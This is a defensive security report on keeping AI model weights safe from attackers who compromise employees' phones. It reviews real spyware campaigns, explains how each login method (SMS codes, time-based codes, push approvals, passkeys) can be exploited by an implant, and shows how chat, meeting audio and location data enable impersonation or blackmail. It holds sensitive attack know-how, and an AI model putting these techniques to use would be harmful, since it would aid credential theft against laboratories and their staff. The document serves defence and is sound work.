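# Keeping AI Model Weights Safe When an Employee's Phone Is Compromised

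## Why a laboratory should assume that some phones are compromised

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, stored in very large matrices. Anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of computing, and whoever copies the weights gets the result without paying for it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, ranked that financial loss as the smaller harm. A thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer loses all control over who runs the model and for what purpose.

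A well-equipped attacker can take over an AI company employee's phone without the employee doing anything. Anyone who designs or judges a laboratory's access system therefore has to know whether an attacker could use that phone to reach the weights.

### From laptop to cluster

Companies keep weights mostly in data centres, on or near the chips that run them. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on laboratory security, said in May 2025 that some researchers still had copies on their own laptops and that she expected companies to scale this back.

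A researcher normally reaches the weights in stages. She opens her laptop, often a managed device, which her employer owns, configures and can lock remotely. She signs in to a login service, a central server that checks identity for the company's other systems. The service gives her laptop a session token, a piece of data that lets her continue without logging in again at every step. She then connects to the cluster, the linked machines in the data centre, and starts a job that reads the weights from storage.

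On paper the phone has no part in this. In practice it often sits at the login step, because the login service wants proof of identity and several common proofs live on a phone. Security engineers call these proofs factors:

- A password is a secret that the user knows and types in.
- A text-message code is a short number that the service sends to the user's phone number.
- An authenticator app proves identity by a short-lived code, or by a prompt on which the user taps "approve".
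- A passkey is a private key that signs a challenge from the login service, in place of a password. A synced passkey travels between the user's devices through a cloud account. A device-bound passkey cannot leave the hardware that created it.
- A hardware security key is a small separate device that holds device-bound passkeys and requires a touch to use them.

An attacker who controls the phone gains much more from some of these than from others.

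*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a scale of five security levels for how much effort a laboratory should expect from its attackers. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should stop.

| Level | Attacker that the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
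| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-grade hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (the claim at this level is only that the system could plausibly stop them) |

SL4 and SL5 are the levels meant to address attacks by states. No laboratory publishes its level, but on 30 May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few very advanced ones had perhaps begun on parts of SL4, and that some were well below these levels. Her estimate is one informed person's impression, and it is old by the standards of the field. If it was even roughly right, most laboratories in 2025 had not yet built defences against the kind of attacker that has historically had the best phone exploits.

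### What an implant collects

An implant is spyware that runs on a device with enough privilege to read its data and use its sensors. A zero-click attack installs one without any action by the phone's owner. The best public account of such an implant comes from Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software that found one on its own employees' phones. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Dissects Spyware Used in iOS Zero-Click Attacks* reports that several dozen iPhones belonging to senior employees were attacked. Kaspersky named the campaign Operation Triangulation and the implant TriangleDB.

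The attack began with an iMessage that the recipient never saw. Its attachment exploited flaws in the phone's software to give the attackers root privileges, the highest on the system. Kaspersky's engineers listed 24 commands that the attackers could then send, in a report on the company's research site, Securelist. One command copied the keychain, the iPhone's store of passwords, certificates and cryptographic keys, as soon as the owner unlocked the phone. Others fetched any file or reported the phone's coordinates, speed and direction of travel.

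In a second analysis on Securelist, Kaspersky described further modules for collecting data. One recorded from the microphone, for what the engineers took to be three hours by default, and the operators could set it to stop whenever the screen came on. Others copied WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages. Another extracted text that the phone had recognised in the owner's pictures, so the operators could get searchable text from a photo of a whiteboard. The location module used mobile-network data when GPS failed.

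The attackers also tried to avoid detection. Before installing the implant, they checked whether the phone might belong to a security researcher, and they deleted logs that could reveal the attack. TriangleDB removed itself after 30 days unless the operators extended that period. It ran only in memory, so restarting the phone erased it, but the attackers could reinfect the phone by sending another message.

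Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a newer payload, GHOSTBLADE, which a suspected Russian espionage group put on iPhones in Ukraine. It collected a slightly different set of data: the keychain, message databases, calendar, notes, contacts, location history, saved Wi-Fi passwords, and browser cookies, where websites commonly keep session tokens. GHOSTBLADE did not run continuously, but this hardly limits the theft of logins, because one pass over the phone takes the passwords and any sessions open at that moment.

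### Evidence of targeting

The only public claim linking such attacks to an AI company is disputed. In June 2025 iVerify, a firm that sells spyware detection for phones, reported possible attacks on six iPhones in the United States and Europe. According to Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S.*, the phones had ties to a European government, an American political campaign, media organisations and an AI company. iVerify's chief operating officer told Axios that groups linked to the Chinese state had previously surveilled or hacked the known potential targets.

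The evidence consists mainly of crashes. iVerify's *What's in a (Nick)name* describes crash data gathered from nearly 50,000 devices between April 2024 and January 2025. It reports a rare crash in the part of iOS that handles iMessage traffic, triggered when a contact's name or picture changed. The crash appeared only on phones of people a state might plausibly want to watch. On one phone, several message folders were modified about 20 seconds after the crash, and investigators later found them empty. A senior EU official's phone crashed in the same way about 30 days before Apple warned the official of a spyware attack.

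All of this is suggestive. iVerify claimed only "moderate confidence", and its *The Attack Surface in Your Pocket* does not call the evidence proof. iVerify's researchers conceded that a user deleting messages in bulk could have emptied the folders. They also wrote that an attacker would need only a phone number or Apple ID, but in their own tests an update got through only between people who had already been in contact.

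Apple rejected the claim. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* quotes a statement in which Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, called the flaw a conventional software bug that Apple had fixed in iOS 18.3 and said the company knew of no credible sign that anyone had exploited it. Apple has far more data than iVerify, but it also has a reputation to protect, and iVerify has a product to sell. An outsider cannot settle the dispute, so the case for caution should not rest on it.

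A firmer case came on 2 September 2026, when the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed that a zero-click attack through iMessage had put Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group, on a Serbian student activist's iPhone. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) dates the infection to December 2025 or January 2026 and reports that the attacker can do anything the user can do on the phone, and can also covertly switch on the microphone and camera. The researchers believe that Apple had fixed the vulnerability by iOS 18.4.1. Apple released that version in April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*, so the phone was probably missing an update about eight months old. Prompt updating would likely have prevented the infection, but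 an employer should expect the same lapse somewhere among several hundred personal phones.

Starting in late October 2026, Apple sent spyware warnings to users in 99 countries, including German members of parliament and government officials. BusinessToday's *iPhone spyware alert* relays a *Financial Times* report that the attackers used a zero-click flaw and needed only their targets' phone numbers. According to the same report, officials thought a state was almost certainly behind the attack. Nobody has publicly named the state or the spyware vendor. A warning means Apple believes someone targeted that person specifically, but, as IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* stresses, it does not show that the attack worked.

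Some of the people who target a student activist or a German politician would also care about an AI laboratory, but the broader risk is that their hacking tools no longer stay with their first owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces an exploit kit, a ready-made bundle of attacks, through three users in 2025. A surveillance vendor's customer had it in February. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year, profit-seeking criminals operating from China had spread it across fake financial sites. Google does not know how the kit passed from one user to the next, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

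DarkSword, the kit that delivered GHOSTBLADE, spread faster. Google's analysts saw several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups using it from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and within a week a newer version was on GitHub, the public code-sharing site, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026). In one case, a variant began infecting an iPhone when an advert loaded as the owner scrolled through Instagram. Both kits work only on older versions of iOS, and most of the criminals using them wanted cryptocurrency or passwords. But iVerify also detected the kits on the phones of company employees, all at or below the rank of managing director, so a laboratory that protects only its executives' phones would leave employees like these exposed.

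If criminals can get last year's espionage tools, then even a laboratory aiming only for SL3 on the RAND scale has to plan for compromised phones. Apple's App Store does not reliably keep spyware out either. *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (The Hacker News, December 2026) describes spyware that spent six months there posing as a support app for Italian users.

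None of these investigations reports a theft of model weights through a phone. The closest is iVerify's contested claim of an attempt to compromise a phone, which does not mention weights. This absence is only weak evidence that such thefts have not happened, because the implants described above erase their traces, and a thief who logs in with an employee's real credentials looks to the company like that employee at work.

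### Four hundred phones

How likely is it that at least one phone in a laboratory is compromised? An illustrative calculation, with made-up inputs, gives a feel for it. Suppose 400 employees carry one phone each, and each phone has a 0.5% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a given phone stays clean is 0.995. The chance that all of them do is 0.995^400, or about 13%. So the chance of at least one compromise is

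1 - 0.995^400 ≈ 87%,

and the expected number of compromised phones is two.

Nobody knows the true rate. Help Net Security reports that iVerify, a vendor, estimates 1.07 infections per 1,000 among the consumer iPhones it monitors. That figure covers ordinary consumers and is not a yearly rate, but in the same formula it gives about a 35% chance that at least one phone is compromised. Giving fewer people access to the weights lowers the risk, but it remains high. With 50 phones at the original 0.5% rate, the chance is 22% in one year and 71% over five.

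The weak point of the sum is its assumption that phones are compromised independently. A state that wants something from one employer pays once for an exploit that works on current phones, draws up a list of staff, and uses it on one person after another. One campaign compromised several dozen phones at Kaspersky. IBTimes UK describes a Citizen Lab investigation of another, in which attackers used malicious adverts to target devices at a single broadcaster, Al Jazeera, in 2024 and 2025.

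The same yearly risk of 0.5% per phone could also arise if somebody mounts a campaign against the laboratory in one year out of 20, and the campaign compromises each phone with a probability of 10%. The probability of at least one compromise in a year then falls to about 5%, but in a year with a campaign the attacker holds some 40 phones at once.

Any safeguard that relies on two people then becomes much weaker. Suppose a laboratory uses two-person approval, where the system requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action, and both approve on their phones. If compromises are independent, the chance that the attacker holds both of two particular phones in a year is 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. Under the campaign it is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000, which is twenty times higher. An attacker with 40 phones can also look for any suitable pair among them. And if a state badly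 wants the laboratory's models, there is little reason to assume that the risk stays at 0.5%, because the state can keep trying until it has the phone it needs.

### The design goal

It is worth trying to keep every phone clean. Updates defeat most known exploits, Coruna stops if Lockdown Mode (an optional iPhone setting that switches off features attackers favour) is on, and phones are becoming harder to attack. But a laboratory cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Restarting an iPhone or updating its software can erase the traces of DarkSword. Apple's warnings also miss some compromised phones, since the researchers behind iVerify's figures knew of no warning that had reached a phone on which they had confirmed DarkSword or Coruna.

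It is safer to design the access system so that an attacker who controls one employee's phone and nothing else cannot reach the weights. This goal, called phone-independent access in this report, applies to every employee's phone, including those of the help-desk worker who resets lost logins and the researcher who uses the cluster every day. It does not cover an attacker who has also taken over the researcher's laptop or bribed her, though her phone may still help him by revealing who she is and what she is working on.

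A laboratory can test whether it meets this goal without finding an implant. Its security team can assume that a phone is fully compromised, give a tester everything on it, and see what the tester can reach. Because attack campaigns compromise phones in batches, the team should also run the test with several phones at once, including those of two people who can approve each other's requests.

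## Which login methods fail when the phone is compromised

A tester who holds a researcher's compromised phone will probably start by trying to log in as her. How far he gets depends on which proofs of identity the login service accepts and whether he can copy the secret behind each one or only use it while he controls the phone.

An attacker who has copied a secret from the phone can log in from his own computer a month later, even if the owner has since wiped or replaced the phone. If the secret cannot leave the phone, he has to make the phone use it for him, and he loses that ability when the implant is gone. Even so, a single login may be enough for him to steal data or register his own login method.

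Most phone-based login methods are used with a password, and the phone often holds that too. According to Apple's *Keychain data protection*, passwords saved in the iPhone's Safari browser are available whenever the phone is unlocked. Passwords for mail accounts and for a VPN, an encrypted connection into an employer's network, become available when the owner first unlocks the phone after a restart, and stay available when she locks it again. If a researcher never saves or types her work password on her phone, an attacker can't get it from there, but he may still get it by phishing, which means luring her to a false login page.

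### Text-message codes

A text-message code leaves no lasting secret on the phone, because the login service generates a new code for each login and accepts it only once, usually within a few minutes. But an attacker who has the password can start a login on his own computer and read the code through the implant when it arrives. If the service requires only the password and the code, he can then log in.

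An attacker with an implant on the phone can read text-message codes as they arrive, but he cannot save them up for later because each code doesn't exist until the service creates it. In this respect, text messages are better against an implant than the authenticator-app codes that often replace them. Their bad reputation comes largely from a different attack, in which a thief persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to his own SIM card and receives her codes without touching her phone.

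### Time-based codes

M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, set out the standard way for an app to produce codes without receiving any message. At set-up, the login service and the app come to share a random secret, K, which the service usually displays as a square barcode for the phone to scan. From then on, each side calculates the code for itself:

T = floor((t − T0) / X)

code = Truncate(HMAC(K, T))

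Here t is the current time in seconds since the start of 1970, T0 is normally 0 and X is normally 30 seconds, so T is the number of full 30-second intervals that have passed since the start of 1970. At 59 seconds T is 1, and at 60 seconds it becomes 2. HMAC is a keyed hash function whose output nobody can predict without the key, and Truncate shortens that output to a few digits that a person can type.

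Everything in the formula except K is public. At 08:00 UTC on 15 January 2027, for example, t will be 1,800,000,000 and T will be 60,000,000, so anyone who has K can work out the code for that moment today. Each code expires within a minute or so, but a copy of K yields every future code until the service replaces the secret. Wiping the phone doesn't invalidate the attacker's copy, and restoring the app from a backup brings back the same K.

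The standard includes defences against someone who intercepts a single code. The service must reject a code it has already accepted, and M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing at most one extra interval for network delay. But an attacker who has K can wait for the next interval and generate a new code. They also report that the best attack on the underlying function is brute force, which protects the account only while K stays secret.

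An iPhone's secure hardware cannot protect K while the app calculates a code. Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* describes the Secure Enclave as a key manager isolated from the main processor. It works with only one type of key pair, and only with pairs it created itself. K is a secret shared with the login service rather than a key pair, so an iPhone app must load K into ordinary memory to use it.

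Android is more flexible because apps can import keys into secure hardware, including keys for a version of HMAC that the code standard permits, according to Android Developers' *Android Keystore system*. An Android app could therefore keep K secure in that hardware after set-up, provided no implant was on the phone to capture it during set-up. But an app that also offers backups needs a copy of K that can leave the phone.

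### When the codes are also in the cloud

People want such backups because losing a phone could otherwise lock them out of many accounts at once. The August 2023 breach of the software company Retool shows the risk of having them. According to Retool, several employees received text messages about their health insurance that claimed to come from the IT department. One employee followed the link to a fake login page and filled it in, including the code it requested. An attacker then phoned the employee, imitating a colleague's voice with what Retool called a deepfake, and obtained one more code.

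The attacker used that code to register his own device on the employee's account at Okta, which provided Retool's login service, and from there he got into the employee's Google account. The employee had let the Google Authenticator app save its secrets to that account, so the attacker also had the codes for Retool's VPN and internal administration systems. He took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry, by changing email addresses and resetting passwords.

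No phone was hacked in this case. By Retool's account, the attacker got in with the employee's login, two codes and a registered device of his own. Synchronisation then let him reach the customer-support system, which a Google session alone would not have opened.

Retool blamed Google for steering users towards synchronisation while giving administrators no central way to disable it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, faulted Retool for not reviewing the app thoroughly. Both criticisms seem fair. Retool was explaining its own failure and offered no evidence for the deepfake, but its description of how the attacker moved from one account to the next is more credible because it is specific and unflattering to the company.

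Other authenticator apps have had trouble with backups too. *Security and Privacy Failures in Popular 2FA Apps* (Gilsenan, Shakir and colleagues, 2023) examined the backup features of widely used apps that produce time-based codes, and flagged some for a serious flaw in how they implemented or used encryption. An implant can take K from the phone itself, even if the backup is perfectly encrypted. A badly protected backup gives the attacker a second place to look for K, and he may then not need an implant.

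### Synced passkeys

Passkeys do not use a shared secret. Apple's *About the security of passkeys* explains that the device creates a pair of keys for each account and gives the service only the public one. An attacker who breaks into the service cannot use anything stored there to log in as the user.

The private key of a synced passkey still has to reach the user's other devices. *Syncable Authenticators*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that a key that can sync can also be exported. Apple encrypts passkeys as they pass through its servers so that it cannot read them, but the devices at either end must be able to use them. Apple tells app developers that using an ordinary private key from the keychain involves briefly copying it, unencrypted, into system memory. Apple's statement is about keychain keys in general, and it may handle passkeys more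 carefully, but a laboratory should assume that an implant with full control of the phone can copy synced passkeys.

Requiring a Face ID check adds little protection. An app can attach a condition to a keychain item, such as a successful face scan. According to Apple, the Secure Enclave checks the condition and then releases the item to the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. An attacker who controls the kernel has to wait until the owner uses the item, but can copy it then.

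Synchronisation also copies secrets to the phone that the owner never put there. Suppose a researcher signs in to her personal Apple account on her work laptop and creates a passkey there for the laboratory's login service. The passkey syncs to her phone, even if she has never used the phone for work. An old tablet on the same account may also receive it. The laboratory then has to worry about every device on the account, and it probably doesn't know that most of them exist.

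A compromised phone can also help an attacker add his own device to the owner's synchronised keychain. A new device joins either with the approval of a device already in the keychain or through a recovery process. Apple's *Secure iCloud Keychain recovery* describes recovery as requiring a reply to a text message and, for accounts with two-factor authentication, the passcode of one of the owner's devices. Apple also limits the number of guesses. These measures hinder a stranger who has stolen only the account password. An attacker with an implant on the phone can read the text message, and he may be able to record the passcode as the owner types it, in which case the limit on guesses wouldn't stop him.

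Apple says it designed the system to protect passkeys even if someone takes over the user's account or breaks into iCloud. Apple does not promise the same protection against an attacker who already controls one of the user's trusted devices.

### Passkeys held in the phone's chip

A device-bound passkey in secure hardware is the strongest of the phone-based methods, because an implant normally cannot copy it. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the chip is designed to keep sensitive data safe even when an attacker has compromised the main processor's kernel. Apps can request a signature from the Secure Enclave, but they never receive the private key.

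Android Developers also says that an attacker who has compromised Android cannot extract hardware-backed keys, but may be able to use any app's keys on that phone. Using the key is enough to log in. The login service sends a random challenge, the attacker gets the phone to sign it, and the service lets him in.

The main obstacle is the fingerprint, face or passcode check. Android Open Source Project's *Authentication* describes how Android handles it:

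1. The owner touches the fingerprint sensor, and a program in the secure area checks the print.
2. If it matches, that program issues a token, which records the time and carries a signature made with a key that only the secure components share.
3. Android carries the token to the program that holds the passkey.
4. That program verifies the token and decides from its timestamp whether to allow the signature.

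An attacker who controls Android cannot forge the token, because he lacks the key that signs it. But he controls the system that carries the token and decides what to ask the chip to sign. How much he can do with this depends on how the app's developer set up the signing key. Some keys stay usable for a set period after the owner unlocks them, and during that period the attacker can obtain signatures without her. Others require her approval for each operation, so he has to wait until she expects a prompt and then substitute his own request. She approves it, thinking it is for her own login, and when her login fails, she tries again.

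A passcode is weaker here than a fingerprint. The owner's passcode passes through Android on its way to the secure area, so an attacker who controls Android could plausibly record it once and submit it again whenever he wanted a token. If the key accepts only a fingerprint or a face, and requires a new check for each operation, he has to wait for the owner. Android Developers present the user check mainly as a defence against a compromised app, which is a weaker threat than an attacker who controls the whole system.

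iPhone apps vary in the same way. The Secure Enclave evaluates the face or fingerprint itself, so the attacker cannot simply declare that the check succeeded. But the sample code in Apple's guide for developers requires only that the phone be unlocked. Developers have to add a further setting if they want Face ID or Touch ID before each use, and the setting Apple gives as an example accepts the passcode as a fallback.

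A laboratory that allows such passkeys needs to know where each key is stored, but checks run on the phone become unreliable once someone has compromised Android (Android Developers Blog, 2017). The login service should instead verify an attestation, a certificate from the secure hardware that describes the key and the conditions on its use. The hardware may still have flaws, and researchers have extracted supposedly protected keys from several generations of Samsung's Galaxy phones.

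### Push approvals

With push approval, the user approves a login by tapping "approve" on a prompt from an authenticator app. The app usually signs the answer with a key it created at set-up, which proves that the answer came from the registered phone. An attacker who controls the phone can start a login on his own computer and approve it himself, unless the app keeps its key in secure hardware and requires a new fingerprint or face scan for each approval. In that case, as with a device-bound passkey, he has to trick the owner into approving his request.

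With number matching, the login page shows a number that the user must enter on her phone. This works well against an attacker who has only her password and sends repeated prompts in the hope that she will approve one to make them stop, because she cannot see the number on the attacker's screen. An attacker with an implant on the phone can read the number on his own screen and enter it through the implant, so number matching gives little or no extra protection against him.

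Whether the attacker can still approve logins after the implant is gone depends on where the app stores its approval key. If the key is in ordinary storage, he can copy it and perhaps answer prompts from his own device until the service cancels the registration. If it is in secure hardware, he can no longer approve logins once the implant is gone. A laboratory therefore has to ask its vendor where the app stores the key, because two apps with identical prompts can store it differently.

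### Scanning a code with the phone

A passkey stored on a phone can also log its owner in on a laptop that doesn't have the passkey. The laptop displays a QR code, the phone scans it, the owner approves with her face or fingerprint, and the phone signs the login challenge. Apple notes that this works with other makers' devices if they are physically close. The phone and laptop typically use Bluetooth to confirm that they are.

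When an employee logs in on a laptop using a passkey on a phone, the laptop never receives the private key, which is useful if the laptop belongs to someone else. For a laboratory, however, this makes login on a well-protected work laptop depend on a personal phone. An attacker who has copied a synced passkey can log in without scanning anything. If the passkey is device-bound, the attacker needs the phone to sign the login and must still get past the same fingerprint or face check.

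The proximity requirement offers limited protection. It stops a distant attacker from using an uncompromised phone, but the phone and the computer that is logging in carry out the check themselves, and an attacker may control both. The login service receives a signed response and generally cannot independently verify how far apart the two devices were.

### Why phishing resistance is not enough

Retool concluded from its breach that companies should use hardware security keys, because these produce no code for an employee to read out. Passkeys on phones would have removed that risk too. The browser or operating system ties each passkey to the website that created it, so a fake page cannot obtain a response that works on the real one. Each login also uses a new random challenge, so a response cannot be reused later. For these reasons, NIST counts properly configured synced passkeys as resistant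 to phishing.

All of this protects an uncompromised device from a fake website. An attacker who has compromised the phone can use the laboratory's real login page, receive a fresh challenge, and either have the phone sign it or sign it with a copied key. Every check on the website's address succeeds because the address is correct.

The same problem affects the User Verified marker, which a passkey response can include to indicate that the device has just checked a fingerprint, face or PIN. NIST expects login services to inspect this marker. But the passkey's own private key signs it, so someone with a copy of the key can produce a response reporting a fingerprint check when nobody touched a sensor. The marker is more reliable when the key cannot leave secure hardware, though it still does not show that the owner knew which login she was approving.

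Another marker, Backup Eligible, shows whether a passkey can be copied to other devices, and a login service can use it to refuse synced passkeys. Refusing them would remove the login methods that give an attacker a lasting copy of a passkey. It would not make access independent of the phone, because a device-bound passkey on the phone can still produce a valid login while the implant is active.

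The table compares what the attacker gets from each login method itself. It leaves out what the attacker gets by logging in, such as a session token or a newly registered device. These can still work after the phone is wiped, whichever method the attacker used.

| Method | What the attacker can copy | What he can use only during the compromise | What remains after the phone is wiped |
|---|---|---|---|
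| Text-message code | Each code as it arrives | New codes sent to the phone | Nothing, once the last code expires |
| Time-based code | The shared secret, unless the app keeps it in secure hardware | Code generation, if the secret is in secure hardware | Every future code until the service replaces a copied secret |
| Push approval, with or without number matching | The approval key, if the app keeps it in ordinary storage | Approvals made on the phone; these may need the owner's fingerprint or face | A copied key, until the service cancels the registration |
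| Synced passkey | The private key, and probably other passkeys and passwords on the same cloud account | The phone's ability to approve new devices for the account | Copied keys, until each service removes them; any device he added to the account |
| Device-bound passkey in the phone's chip | Nothing, if the chip works as designed | Signatures; these may need the owner's fingerprint or face | Nothing |
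| Scanning a code with the phone | The private key if the passkey is synced; nothing if it is device-bound | Signatures for logins on other computers | A copied synced passkey; nothing if it is device-bound |

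## What messages, meetings and location reveal

If a laboratory moves every login method off its employees' phones, an attacker with an implant on one phone can no longer use that phone to log in as its owner. But he can still read her messages, listen to her meetings and track her movements, and some of what he learns may help him reach the weights another way.

### Work chat and email

People ask for help in work chat, so it fills with details of how the company's systems connect. Suppose a researcher writes that her job cannot read a model file. A colleague replies with the name of the storage system, the group she needs to join and the manager who approves requests. Someone else adds that the manager is away until Monday and names his deputy. Nobody has broken a rule, but an attacker reading the chat now knows which system to target and whose approval he needs.

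Some messages also contain credentials. An engineer may paste an access key into chat to help a colleague. Such a key often belongs to a program rather than a person, so whoever has it can use it without a fingerprint check or an approval prompt. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected secret. The estimate is for code, but people are unlikely to be more careful in chat.

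The attacker may be able to read more than the messages stored on the phone. A chat app normally keeps its own session token, which often lets him search years of history on the company's server. He can therefore get into the company's chat even if the phone is useless for logging in to the cluster. Email works the same way, and it also gives him password-reset links, which are enough to get into some services.

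### Why encryption does not help

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's device encrypts a message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. This protects messages from someone who taps the network or breaks into the company that runs the service. But the recipient's phone has to decrypt each message to display it, and an implant can read it there. *State-backed spyware attacks are targeting Signal and WhatsApp users, CISA warns* (Cluley, 2025) reports a warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that attackers were targeting phones instead of trying to crack the encryption.

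The attackers behind Operation Triangulation copied messages from the databases where apps store them. According to Kaspersky's analysis on Securelist, the modules that did this shared the same code and differed in the queries they ran, so targeting another app probably took little work.

ResidentBat is Android spyware that Reporters Without Borders analysed after an attack on a journalist. It reads messaging apps by monitoring the screen, so encrypting the stored messages would not have stopped it. It also needs no exploit, because it uses only permissions that Android ordinarily grants to apps.

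An attacker can sometimes read encrypted messages without compromising the phone's software. Signal lets users link a second device to their account, and SecurityWeek reports that Russian attackers have exploited this feature to spy on conversations in real time. The FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) warns of a phishing campaign that took over individual accounts without breaking the encryption.

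Group chats make the problem worse because one compromised phone exposes the whole conversation. If a channel has 60 members and each phone independently has the earlier illustrative 0.5% risk of compromise per year, the chance that an attacker can read the channel at some point in the year is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%. Disappearing messages leave fewer old messages for the attacker to read, but he can copy new ones before they disappear.

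### Meetings and whiteboards

The microphone picks up things nobody writes down, such as why an approach failed or which weakness the security team has not yet fixed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list research reviews, debugging sessions, incident rooms and architecture discussions among the conversations a spy would want to record.

Triangulation's microphone module was well suited to recording meetings. It recorded only if the battery was more than 10% charged, and it compressed the sound with Speex, a format designed for speech. It could be set to stop when the screen came on, but the operators would lose little of the conversation in a meeting, where most phones lie on the table with their screens off. At 16 kilobits per second, a plausible rate for compressed speech, three hours of sound take up about 22 megabytes, roughly the size of a handful of photos.

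An attacker can listen to a meeting through any compromised phone in the room, even if its owner is not on the speaker's team. This is why some organisations keep phones out of sensitive meetings.

The camera is probably less useful. A phone in a pocket or flat on a table captures almost nothing, though one on a stand or held up for a video call might capture a screen or a whiteboard. Offices do leave a lot in view. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers at 46 companies in eight countries tried to capture sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. The testers could choose where to look, so the figure is weak evidence of what a phone's camera would capture by chance. The owner's own photos of whiteboards are probably a better source, because she has already framed and focused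 them.

### Calendars, contacts and movements

An attacker can find project names, attendee lists and travel dates in a work calendar, and colleagues' private numbers in the contact list. Some zero-click attacks need only a phone number, so the attacker can use the contacts on one phone as the target list for the next attack.

Spyware routinely collects messages, meeting details and location. Citizen Lab's *Something to Remember Us By* examines spyware inside a doctored copy of a legitimate Android app. The spyware requested access to the calendar, contacts and precise location, including location when the app was not in use. TriangleDB, another piece of spyware, included altitude in its location reports, according to Kaspersky's *TriangleDB*.

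A single location rarely reveals much, but a few weeks of location data show where the phone's owner lives, which hotels she uses and whether she visits the data centre. With data from several phones at the same laboratory, the attacker can also see who meets whom outside the office. He may be able to identify the few people with physical access to the machines, even if the company keeps their names off its website and out of its staff directory.

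### How information becomes access

An attacker can use what he has learned to pass as a colleague. Hackers did this at the games company Electronic Arts (EA) in 2021. *EA just suffered a major hack* (Vanian, 2021) reports that they stole the source code of the football game FIFA 21 and of Frostbite, software that also powers several of EA's other games.

A representative of the hackers described the attack to Motherboard, a technology publication:

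1. The group bought stolen browser cookies online for $10 and used them to get into EA's Slack, its workplace chat.
2. They wrote to IT support, explained that they had lost their phone at a party, and asked for a login token.
3. IT support gave them one. The representative said that this worked twice.
4. Inside the company network, they found a service that developers used to compile games, logged in, and created a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from which they could see more of the network.
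5. They accessed one more service and downloaded the source code.

The hackers claimed to have 780 gigabytes of data. They were trying to sell it, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but they supplied screenshots of the chats, and EA confirmed the outline of their account.

EA's hackers started with a stolen chat session, and an implant on an employee's phone can supply one too. The attacker could also send messages from her usual device after months of reading how she writes, advantages that EA's hackers may not have had. If a suspicious colleague asks in the same chat whether she wrote a message, the attacker can answer for her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that remote work removes many of the informal checks that would expose him, such as asking her across a desk. Retool's attacker imitated an employee's voice, and a phone that has recorded a few meetings would supply plenty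 of samples.

Impersonating the phone's owner is risky for the attacker because messages sent from her account normally also appear on her laptop, where she may notice one she did not write. An attacker who broke into her phone with an expensive exploit may prefer to send nothing and use what he reads to choose his next target.

An attacker can use the information on a compromised phone to choose the next device to target. If two people must approve a sensitive action, the chat history shows which pairs approve each other's requests, so an attacker who can compromise only a few more phones knows which ones he needs. The calendar shows when and where a researcher will be travelling, which helps an attacker who wants the researcher's laptop. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, capable attackers can get at devices left in hotel rooms, and countries often access travellers' devices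 at airports under the guise of a security inspection.

The target may also be a person. Private messages can reveal debts, an affair or a grievance against a manager, which an attacker can use to plan a bribe or blackmail. Phone-independent access does not prevent bribery or laptop compromise, and an attacker who has read a researcher's messages for a month is much more likely to succeed at either. A laboratory that treats phone compromise, laptop theft and bribery as unrelated risks will therefore underestimate how often they occur together.

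### When the discussions are what the attacker wants

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report carried by The Star, describes how a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but reportedly did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

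OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private person with no links to a foreign state, and they did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board afterwards that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

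The story relies on two unnamed sources, and without a police investigation outsiders have little evidence of who the hacker was or how far the intrusion went. The *Times* did not report how the hacker got in, so the case is not evidence about phones. It does show that a company can lose details of how it designs its models even when it keeps an intruder away from the models themselves.

### Weights are large and methods can be small

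Weights are hard to leak by accident because they are so big. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, about 90,000 times the size of the three-hour recording above. To steal the weights, an attacker has to move all that data out of a data centre, and a company can watch for such a transfer or cap it.

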